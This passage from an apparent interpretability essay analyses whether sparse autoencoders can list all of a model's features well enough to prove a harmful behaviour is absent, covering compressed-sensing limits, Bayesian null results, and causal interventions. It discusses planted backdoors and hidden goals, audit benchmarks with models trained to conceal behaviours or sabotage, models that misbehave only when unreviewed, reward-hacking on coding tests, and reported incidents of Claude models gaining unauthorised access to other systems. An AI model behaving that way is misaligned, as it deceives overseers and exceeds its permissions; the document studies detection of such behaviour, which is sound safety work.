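Elhage and colleagues treat being able to list features as equivalent to being able to *unfold* activations. Unfolding an activation means working out how active each neuron would be in an imaginary, larger network. This network computes the same things as the real one but has a separate neuron for every feature.

Let $D$ be a matrix whose $n$ columns are the feature directions, each of length 1, and let $f$ be the list of feature strengths. If the activation $x$ has $d$ dimensions, then

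$$x = Df, \qquad n > d.$$

Listing the features means finding $D$, and unfolding means finding $f$ for any given $x$. Someone who can unfold activations already has a list, because every coordinate of $f$ is a feature. Getting from $D$ to $f$ is harder, because it requires an assumption, such as sparsity, that identifies the right $f$. The field of *compressed sensing* studies how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

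The equation holds only if features are single directions that add together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) states this assumption explicitly. If the network stores anything in another form, a list of directions will miss it.

Whether sparsity singles out one $f$ depends on how much the directions overlap. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between any two different columns of $D$, a quantity that *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) calls the *coherence* of the dictionary. If an activation is a sum of $k$ features, and

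$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer features adds up to the same activation. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits this uniqueness theorem to papers by David Donoho and colleagues from 2001 and 2003.

To prove this, suppose that two different codes $f$ and $g$, each with at most $k$ active features, give the same activation. Then $D(f-g) = 0$, so a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions is zero. Let $c$ be the weight with the largest absolute value, and take the dot product of the sum with its direction. That direction contributes $c$, and each of the at most $2k-1$ other directions contributes at most $\mu|c|$ in absolute value. They can cancel $c$ only if $(2k-1)\mu \geq 1$, which means that $k \geq \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. If $k$ is smaller than this, different codes with at most $k$ active features always give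 different activations.

For a small example, take three unit vectors in a plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, at 120 degrees to one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the condition is $k < 1.5$. If one feature is active, we can recover it. If two are active, we have no guarantee. Since the three vectors sum to zero,

$$2d_1 + d_2 \;=\; d_1 - d_3 \;=\; -d_2 - 2d_3 .$$

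All three codes use two features and reproduce the activation exactly, but they differ in which features are active. We therefore can't use sparsity or reconstruction error to choose between them.

An SAE avoids this ambiguity because it allows no negative strengths, which rules out the second and third codes. But a vector can still have more than one code when all strengths are positive. With five directions spaced 72 degrees apart, $d_1 + d_2$ is the same vector as about $2.62\,d_1 + 1.62\,d_3$, and both codes use two positive strengths. Penalising total strength favours the first code because its total is smaller, whichever features the model used.

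Real activation spaces have far more room than a plane. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, *The Sparsity Gap* gives the lower bound

$$\mu \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}},$$

which the three vectors in the plane meet exactly. For the 32,768 entries and 2,048 dimensions of Ognev and colleagues' largest case, $\mu$ is at least 0.021 even if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, so the theorem covers at most 23 active features, compared with the 128 that their SAEs use. The guaranteed number can't grow quickly either, since *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* shows that it increases only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

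The entries in learned dictionaries are also far from evenly spread. If just two entries have a dot product of 0.7, the guarantee holds only when one feature is active.

These figures describe the worst case, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a known dictionary, the standard result guarantees that minimising total absolute strength recovers any code with up to about $1/(2\mu)$ active features, but *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) calls this pessimistic compared with typical behaviour. Elhage and colleagues cite a more favourable result from compressed sensing, in which the number of dimensions needed is proportional to $k \log(n/k)$. For 128 active features out of 32,768, this is about 710 times an unspecified constant, so 2,048 dimensions could well be enough. Elhage and colleagues claim only that someone with the full list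 could unfold activations "with high probability". This weakens the analogy with a universal quantifier, because the exceptions might be the unusual combinations of features that a safety argument most needs to cover.

All of these results assume that $D$ is complete and correct. Suppose our list for the 120-degree example lacks $d_3$, and $d_3$ is active at strength 1. If strengths can't be negative, the best code is all zeros, and the whole activation ends up in the residual error. With negative strengths allowed, the code $-d_1 - d_2$ fits perfectly, so the residual error doesn't reveal the omission. *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove $\ell^1/\ell^0$-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) covers the intermediate case, in which the sum only approximates the activation. The recovered code is then close to the true one, and how close depends on $k$, $\mu$ and the size of the discrepancy.

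### How much of the list do researchers have?

In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models, and checked how many familiar concepts had their own entries. For each concept, the team ran a prompt that mentioned it and took the five entries most active on the last token. Claude then described these entries, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

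Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them. But the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs, which was evidence that its list of features was incomplete.

But the information may still have been in the code. The team pointed out that a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The SAE might likewise represent a borough that has no entry of its own by combining broader entries. The test therefore shows that the SAE had no dedicated entry for many concepts, but not that the reconstruction had lost them.

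Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. The team compared cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, and found that a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once its frequency exceeded roughly one over the number of live entries, meaning entries that ever activate. The 34-million-entry SAE had only about 12 million live entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. The team thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding the rest with their methods would take more compute than training the model took.

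Under this rule, one step in the Anthropic safety-case sketch seems to require a great deal of compute. To deal with missing features, the hypothetical developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and how many times a feature must appear in an SAE's training data for the SAE to learn it. If, for illustration, a backdoor needed 200 examples and an SAE needed 20, the developer would have to train the SAE on at least a tenth of the model's training data.

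The dictionary would also have to be large enough to include a feature for the trigger. If the training data had 10 trillion tokens and each of the 200 examples contained the trigger once, the trigger would appear once in 50 billion tokens. By the frequency rule, the SAE would need around 50 billion live entries, about 4,000 times as many as the largest SAE for Sonnet has. This estimate extrapolates a long way from three dictionaries and four kinds of everyday concept. A developer could reduce the number by training the SAE on text in which the trigger is common, but would first have to guess what the trigger might be, which listing every feature was supposed to make unnecessary.

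Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) later tested coverage without relying on human concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*. If adding an entry reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the entry contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it increased the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the new entry added it a second time.

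Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 entries, both trained on GPT-2 small. In the larger SAE, 657 entries had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every entry in the smaller one, and such entries tended to improve the reconstruction. One responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. They also found new entries at each of four doublings in dictionary size, up to 12,288 entries. This is good evidence that some of the residual error in small SAEs comes from features they have not learned, which fits the analysis of absent features by Engels and colleagues.

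### Is there a final list to find?

Larger dictionaries add new features, but they also reorganise the features that smaller ones had already found. The SAE for Sonnet with a million entries had one feature for San Francisco, the next size up had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. This is called *feature splitting*. It means that the list of features may have no natural end, so researchers might never complete it by training larger dictionaries.

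According to Leask and colleagues, a satisfactory list would be unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no item on it breaks down into smaller ones. They call such a list *canonical*, and argue that SAEs don't produce one. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and a second experiment suggests that the entries of large dictionaries aren't atomic.

The sparsity penalty can lead a larger SAE to learn combinations of features instead of the separate features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate directions. A small SAE might learn these six and use two active entries for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use one. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have strength 1, the six-entry code has a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" direction has a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.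 The nine-entry code therefore incurs a lower penalty, although it contains no new information.

Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that takes another SAE's dictionary directions as its data. It rewrote each of the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small as a combination of about four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

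However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may include something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They don't know whether a canonical list exists, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. The right unit is still an open question, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes an "atomic interpretable unit" for judging what SAEs find.

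A defender of enumeration can reply that a safety argument needs a complete list of features, but not the only complete list. If one dictionary describes a scene as "blue" plus "square" and another as "blue square", someone who wants to be sure that the model never represents blue can use either.

I think this reply largely answers the complaint that lists aren't unique, but splitting still makes the work harder. A large dictionary might have no entry for deception in general but hundreds for deception in particular settings, such as insurance claims or card games, and reviewers would have to recognise all of them. It would also be harder to tell when the list was finished, because additional entries in the SAE might represent new features or only subdivisions of old ones. Near-duplicate directions also make it less certain which entries were really active, as the compressed-sensing condition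 implies.

### Parts and the connections between them

A complete list of features would still leave out how the features interact. In an example from the Anthropic sketch, a feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan may well activate when the model is writing about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. This may be hard to distinguish from the model considering a harmful plan of its own. The sketch concedes that a feature may be dangerous or harmless depending on the circuit it belongs to, and that developers may need to monitor circuits rather than individual features.

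Elhage and colleagues anticipated this, so their target claim is about circuits. They argue that researchers should start with features because they can generally understand a weight only if they understand what it connects. A weight between two neurons that each respond to several unrelated things has no simple interpretation. Olah adds that claims about what a small enough circuit does become questions of mathematical reasoning. He hopes that researchers could eventually combine these into claims about a whole model.

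So a list of features may be necessary for this kind of safety argument, but it isn't sufficient. The argument also has to cover the circuits that features form. Two layers with 12 million features each have 144 trillion possible direct connections between them, before counting circuits that run through several layers. Most of these connections may be negligible individually, but anyone who claims that *no* deception feature influences a given circuit has to show that they are also negligible when added together.

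### Checking millions of features

Checking every feature would also take one person a long time. At a minute each, the 12 million live entries for Sonnet's middle layer would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. The Anthropic team found too many features to inspect them all and used targeted prompts to search for interesting ones. *Mood Matters* (2026) cautions that some entries may not be interpretable at all.

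Olah answers that features may come in families. Image models have families of features that differ only in orientation or scale, and some language models seem to have neurons for a given token in a given language. A reviewer could then check a family by its rule, much as people can understand a database with millions of rows by learning what its columns mean. Evidence for such families in language models is still limited, and a reviewer could easily miss a harmful feature that belonged to no family.

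The other answer is to have AI label the features. *SAFER* (2025) does this for a *reward model*, a network that scores another model's responses during training. The method compares each feature's activity on preferred and rejected responses in a safety dataset, selects the features that differ most, asks GPT-4o to rate how relevant each one is to safety, and keeps only those with the top score of 5. This makes the job manageable, but it means that most features are never checked. GPT-4o doesn't rate features that fail to distinguish the responses in that dataset, so the method is likely to miss safety problems that nobody anticipated.

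Developers could instead label every feature using a model too weak to deceive them, as the Anthropic sketch proposes. The sketch acknowledges that the subtlest features might require a stronger labeller, which developers would then have to check for deception too, and so on. Relatedly, Olah worries that using AI to audit AI could make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods.

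Even a labeller with 99.9% accuracy would mislabel 12,000 of the 12 million features. If the mistakes were random and a harmful plan involved several features, reviewers would probably still notice at least one of those features. They would have much less protection if the labeller misunderstood or deliberately hid a whole category of features.

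## Can a lossy code show that a behaviour is absent?

A lossy code is more useful for finding a harmful feature than for ruling one out, because a feature that a reviewer doesn't find might be in the part of the activation that the code left out. Finding one still tells the reviewer something about the model, even if the code misses many others. SAEs have had some success at detection. In a blind auditing game run by Anthropic, most of the teams discovered a goal that colleagues had planted in a model, and SAEs were among the techniques available.

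Any incomplete search has this problem, including a search of transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and one contained a fourth incident. The three original findings were still correct, but anyone who had concluded there were only three incidents was wrong.

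### How much does a null result prove?

The answer depends on the method's *detection rate* $r$, which is the probability that it finds the behaviour if the model has it. The *miss rate* is $1-r$. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that the model has the behaviour, and suppose that the method never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}.$$

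If 100 of 1,000 models have the behaviour, $\pi$ is 10%. A method with a detection rate of 15% catches 15 of them. The other 85 are among the 985 models with a null result, so a null result still leaves an 8.6% chance that a model has the behaviour. With a detection rate of 50%, the chance is 50 out of 950, or 5.3%. At 99%, it is 1 out of 901, or about 0.1%.

A positive result would be conclusive in all three cases, because we assumed no false alarms. Even if the method wrongly flags 1% of the 900 harmless models, the weak detector is still useful for finding the behaviour. It raises 15 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so an alarm increases the probability that a model has the behaviour from 10% to 62.5%. A null result reduces it only to 8.7%.

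Repeating a weak test helps only if its misses are partly random. An SAE produces the same code every time it encodes the same activation, so if its dictionary lacks the relevant direction, encoding that activation again adds no information. Different prompts might help by making the model represent the behaviour in other ways, but not if the SAE misses all of those representations too.

### Why do reconstruction scores reveal so little about rare signals?

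It is tempting to treat a high FVE as a high detection rate. To see why this fails, suppose that an activation is

$$x = y + s\,a\,d,$$

where $d$ is a direction of length 1, $a$ is its strength when active, and $s$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of $y$. The variance of $s$ is $p(1-p)$, so the direction adds $p(1-p)a^2$ to the total variance $V$. When $p$ is small, this is very close to $pa^2$. A code that reconstructs $y$ perfectly but omits $d$ therefore has

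$$1 - \mathrm{FVE} \approx \frac{p\,a^2}{V}.$$

Now suppose the direction is active on one token in a million, with $a^2 = V$. This signal is very strong, since its squared length equals the average squared distance of an activation from the mean. Yet omitting it leaves only one millionth of the variance unexplained. A code with an FVE of 99.9% could omit a thousand such directions, and at 83.1%, the average for Ognev and colleagues' separate SAEs, it could omit 169,000.

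The test set may not contain the signal. A random sample of a million tokens has about a 37% chance of containing none on which the direction is active. The code would then get a perfect score on that sample even though it fails completely on the signal.

Measuring the effect on the model's outputs can still miss a rare behaviour if researchers average over tokens. Suppose a code omits a direction that is active on one token in a million, and this cuts the probability of the correct next token from 0.9 to 0.0001 on those tokens. The loss on those tokens rises by $\ln 9000 \approx 9.1$, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000091, about 12,000 times less than the rise of 0.11 for the Gemma Scope SAE on Neuronpedia.

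In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show how SAEs neglect rare features in practice. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four kinds of SAE, all with the right dictionary size and number of active entries. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

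Training put little pressure on the SAEs to learn the rest, because at these frequencies the rarer half of the features, about 1,600, together contribute less than 1% of the variance.

The artificial problem is hard, however. Its activations are about three times as crowded, relative to their number of dimensions, as those in Ognev and colleagues' largest case, by the compressed-sensing measure $k\log(n/k)$. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because when Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

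A feature can also go missing because it overlaps with others. Under simplified assumptions, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a formula for what an SAE recovers. Features that share dimensions with many others come out too weak, and some disappear from the code.

Researchers could catch some of these omissions by checking the residual error for each activation instead of the average error. If an SAE leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, its average squared error is $0.17V$. When it omits a direction with $a^2 = V$, the squared error on that token rises to about $1.17V$, or seven times the average, which a monitor could flag. But a weaker signal, with $a^2 = 0.05V$, would raise the error only to $0.22V$, which is probably within its normal range. A flag would show only that the code had omitted something, without identifying it.

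### Does the residual error contain anything relevant to safety?

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) tested whether SAE codes preserve evidence that a document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. Attempts to detect this are called *membership-inference attacks*. They might reveal, for example, that a company trained its model on a person's private records.

The study splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual error, then trains membership detectors on each part. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection was weaker with only the reconstruction, and detectors trained on the residual error recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors trained on the residual error also outperformed those trained on the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, covering six architecture families.

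A detector could score well by picking up a trivial difference between the two sets of documents, such as length. In the study, text length, vector size and the words in the documents didn't account for the pattern. Chance didn't account for it either, based on a test of how well a detector does with shuffled labels.

These results matter for methods that edit SAE features to remove unwanted information from a model. Such an edit could remove the evidence from the code but leave it in the residual error, where a detector could still find it. An auditor who looked only at the code might then wrongly conclude that the model had never trained on the document.

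But the results don't show that SAEs miss dangerous goals. A detector can pick up a statistical trace in an activation even if no later layer uses it, whereas a goal has to affect the model's behaviour at some point. A goal might therefore leave a larger or more widespread trace, which an SAE would be more likely to capture. However, the detectors learned from labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

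An SAE trained on the original model cannot have learned directions that appeared only after fine-tuning. Auditors who have both versions of the model can examine the change directly. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K K, 2026) does this for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added component. Subtracting the original model's activation from the adapted model's isolates the component's contribution.

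Even so, an SAE trained on the original model can sometimes reveal changes that cruder measures hide. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning pointed in very similar directions, but that such an SAE gave them considerably different codes. A researcher who has the complete vectors can therefore still miss a change by computing only an overall similarity score.

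Evidence from other detection tasks is mixed. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested an image anomaly detector on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations. The detector kept about 96% of its score on average across 40 image categories.

The score is the probability that the system ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. A fall from 0.98 to 0.94, for instance, keeps 96% of the score but triples the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, from 2% to 6%. That may be acceptable for finding most anomalies, but it is a substantial loss for someone trying to show that there are none.

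In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for the base models, but were far less useful for recognising AI-generated text. The language models differed as well as the SAEs, so the lower error may be unrelated to the worse detection.

A more direct check is to train the same detector on the code and on the original activations. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) made this comparison for topic detectors on two Gemma 3 models. The detectors were accurate without the SAE, but the SAE made them smaller and gave their inputs names that people could inspect. For the four-billion-parameter model, detectors using a fixed selection of SAE features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those using the original activations. Researchers can run this check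 only for signals they have examples of, so it can't cover the unknown problems that enumeration is supposed to reveal.

### What about inputs that nobody has run?

Even a lossless code for every activation researchers have collected would not show that a model lacks a behaviour. Suppose a model contains a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 10)$, where $t$ measures how closely the input matches a secret phrase. On any text where $t$ stays below 10, the neuron outputs zero and every later activation is the same as in a model without the neuron, so no code for those later activations could distinguish the two models.

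An exact and readable code could therefore support the claim that a model did not plan something harmful *in this conversation*. To claim that it never would, researchers need evidence about other inputs.

Monitoring the model in use reduces the problem. A developer who encodes the activations in every real conversation will also encode them when the secret phrase appears. But the code then has to work on a kind of activation that nobody has tested it on, so a code that can recover every possible vector is more useful here than one that is exact only on a dataset.

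Researchers can also analyse the weights directly, without running the model. Take a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot z + b)$ from the normalised residual stream $z$. If normalisation limits the length of $z$ to $R$, then $w \cdot z$ can't exceed $\|w\|R$. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, a typical limit is $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$. If $\|w\| = 0.5$ and $b = -30$, the largest possible value of $w \cdot z + b$ is about $-7$, which proves that the neuron is inactive on every input.

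The proof works only because no vector can activate this neuron. A neuron that triggers a hidden behaviour has to be active on some vectors, so to rule out that behaviour, researchers would need to show that no text can produce those vectors. They would have to trace the calculation back through every earlier layer, and simple bounds like this one become looser with each layer.

Another approach is to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. One automated search found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to claim falsely that it had run code. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs but, as with any null result, a longer search might have found some.

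Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used that model to test a method that doesn't require the triggering input. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some context to pick it up with fewer parameters than a model that has to learn it from scratch. Their score is

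$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength of the behaviour after training all the parameters}}.$$

Training 5% of the parameters gave a score of 0.64 for false claims about running code, and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending drugs. These scores match the results of the earlier search.

They also built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the responses. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviours.

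Auditors can't yet draw firm conclusions when this method finds nothing. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, so auditors have no detection rate to put into Bayes' theorem. They also have to supply examples of the behaviour, so they must already suspect it.

### Can a measured miss rate replace exactness?

The strength of a null result depends on the method's detection rate, but not directly on its reconstruction error. If a lossy method catches 99% of the models that have a behaviour, its null results are as informative as those of an exact method with the same detection rate. An exact method could easily have a lower detection rate, because someone still has to interpret the code. On this view, developers should plant behaviours in models and count how many their auditors catch, and should not worry about whether the code is complete.

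Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made measurements of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. If we treat each failed investigation as a null result, and again assume a 10% prior and no false alarms, the success rates imply the following.

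| Tools and models | Success rate | Probability left after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The best tool has the model continue many different pieces of text outside the usual chat format, and doesn't use activations. SAEs provided little benefit on average. Sometimes the information was in the code but the agents failed to use it, which a more exact code wouldn't have fixed. In models that cheated on programming tests, for example, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

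The figures in the right-hand column probably overstate how well a real audit would work. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often auditors would raise false alarms about a harmless model. A real auditor also has no answer key to show which of ten guesses is right.

A single detection rate can also hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. By the same calculation, the chance that the behaviour is present despite a null result would be 0.7% for the first and 7.5% for the second.

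Showing that a method misses very little takes many test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 99%, the auditors would need to catch 299 out of 299. The three saboteurs also had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

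Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a natural behaviour might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent predicted whether a given change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, with access to SAEs, a natural language autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions, though all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Predicting the effect of a prompt change is a different task from discovering a hidden goal, so the result doesn't provide a detection rate for natural goals. But it is a reason not to assume that the detection rates for planted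 goals apply to natural ones.

A modest doubt about this greatly affects the conclusion. Suppose auditors have shown that their method catches 99% of planted behaviours, but there is a 10% chance that it misses the natural version entirely. The overall miss rate is then $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 10.9\%$. With a 10% prior, a null result leaves a 1.2% chance that the model has the behaviour, about eleven times as high as if the 99% rate were certain to apply. Testing the method on more planted models of the same kind would hardly reduce this figure, because most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that natural behaviours differ from planted ones.

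## Why would a causal explanation need the whole activation?

A feature can be present in an activation without affecting what the model does. A model might represent that a request is harmful but refuse it because it contains a word the model always refuses to repeat. To show that the feature causes the refusal, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model still refuses. They encode the activation, change one part of the code, decode the result, and run the remaining layers on it. An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if the features in it affect the model's behaviour as described.

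A lossy code complicates this test, because decoding makes a second change. Let $h$ be the activation, $f$ its code, $D$ the matrix of dictionary directions and $e$ the residual error, so that $h = Df + e$. (The SAE's constant term cancels out below.) If a researcher changes $f$ to $f'$ and passes $Df'$ to the next layer, the activation changes by

$$Df' - h = D(f' - f) - e.$$

The first term is the edit the researcher wanted to make. The second is the loss of the residual error, which would happen even without an edit. Gurnee's substitution test showed that this loss can disturb a model considerably.

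Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and this falls to 0.5 when a researcher deletes a feature from the explanation and replaces the original activation with the decoded result. If the unedited reconstruction already lowers the probability to 0.6, reconstruction error causes most of the fall. The researcher could use 0.6 as the baseline and attribute the remaining 0.1 to the feature, but this measures the feature's effect in a model already impaired by reconstruction error, where the feature might matter more or less than it does in the original model.

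### Comparing a network with an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) develops a general theory of such tests. It treats an explanation as an algorithm that people can understand and that faithfully simplifies what the network does. Researchers write the algorithm as a small causal model whose variables stand for concepts, then match each variable to some part of the network's activations. If the match is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network should lead to the same output.

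Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for carrying the one. The variable is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, its value from 30 + 47, the answer changes from 42 to 32. Researchers then run the network on 17 + 25, replace the part of the activation that supposedly represents the carry with that part's value from 30 + 47, and check whether the network also answers 32.

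This is an *interchange intervention*. The prompt that the network is answering is the *base*, and the prompt that supplies the new value is the *counterfactual*. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of prompts and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the algorithm and the network. An advantage of taking values from another prompt is that the network really produces them, which isn't guaranteed when researchers add noise or write in zeros. But the new part and the rest of the base activation may still form a combination that no prompt would produce.

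### A rotation that loses nothing

A concept used as a variable in a causal explanation may not correspond to any single coordinate of the activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which rotates the activation space and looks for a few of the new axes that behave like the variable.

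In the version that Mueller and colleagues use, $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix with columns $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and the rotated activation is $Q^\top h$. The first $k$ of the new coordinates represent the variable. An interchange intervention takes these from the counterfactual activation $h_c$ and the others from the base activation $h_b$. Rotating back gives

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, u_i^\top (h_c - h_b).$$

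The directions are at right angles to one another, so the edit changes the activation only along the $k$ chosen ones. Gradient descent adjusts the directions until the network's outputs after the intervention match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

DAS is therefore exact without requiring anyone to interpret the whole activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the other $n-k$ dimensions as a subspace for activity that is irrelevant to the hypothesis, and the intervention only has to leave this subspace unchanged. Mueller and colleagues learn only the $k$ directions they need and don't compute the subspace's axes, since the formula preserves the rest automatically.

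The drawback of DAS is that it needs a hypothesis from the start, whereas an SAE might suggest one. It can also be unclear what a direction means, even after a successful search. In one of the two original experiments, DAS found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entailed another, but the matching representation was made of representations of the words themselves.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later made the method easier to use on large models, including the language model Alpaca, by learning the number of dimensions during training instead of requiring a manual search. A rotation can still fail to find a variable. On the addition task, even in its best layer, DAS matched the algorithm for only 65% of pairs in Llama 3.1, and no method did better than chance in Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store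 it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Nonlinear maps might help in the second case, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements from them, but a flexible enough invertible map can fit any algorithm.

### Keeping the residual error

Since Mueller and colleagues require an invertible map, an SAE doesn't qualify by itself. They repair it by adding the base activation's residual error back after every edit:

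$$h = Df + e \quad\longrightarrow\quad h' = Df' + e.$$

Now $h' - h = D(f' - f)$, so the intended edit is the only change. If the researcher edits nothing, the model runs exactly as before. The researcher doesn't need to calculate $e$, because adding $D(f' - f)$ to the original activation has the same effect.

This fixes the test but doesn't explain the error. The vector $e$ still influences the later layers, and nobody knows what it contains. In an interchange intervention, $e$ also comes from the original prompt, so if it contains part of the carry variable, the network receives a carry of 0 from the edited code and part of the old carry of 1 from $e$.

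That might be one reason SAEs did poorly in the benchmark. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for three variables in Gemma 2, as a percentage averaged over layers. Every method except DAS and the whole-activation swap used a separate training step to select which parts to edit.

| What the intervention swaps | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
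|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 76 | 75 | 57 |
| Original coordinates | 63 | 66 | 53 |
| Principal components | 64 | 63 | 47 |
| SAE features, with the error kept | 54 | 64 | 49 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 48 | 49 |

The results for principal components suggest that lost information isn't the main problem. Principal component analysis is also a rotation, so it has no residual error, but it did no better than the original coordinates on average and worse than the SAE for both facts about cities. DAS had an advantage because it was trained on the variables used in the test, and Mueller and colleagues weren't surprised that it won.

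Swapping the whole activation loses nothing, but it came last or tied for second-to-last. It transfers every property of the counterfactual prompt at once, while the tests on cities require an intervention to change, for example, the continent without changing the language. An exact method is useful for this kind of explanation only if it also separates the variables.

### How a partial code can give the wrong verdict

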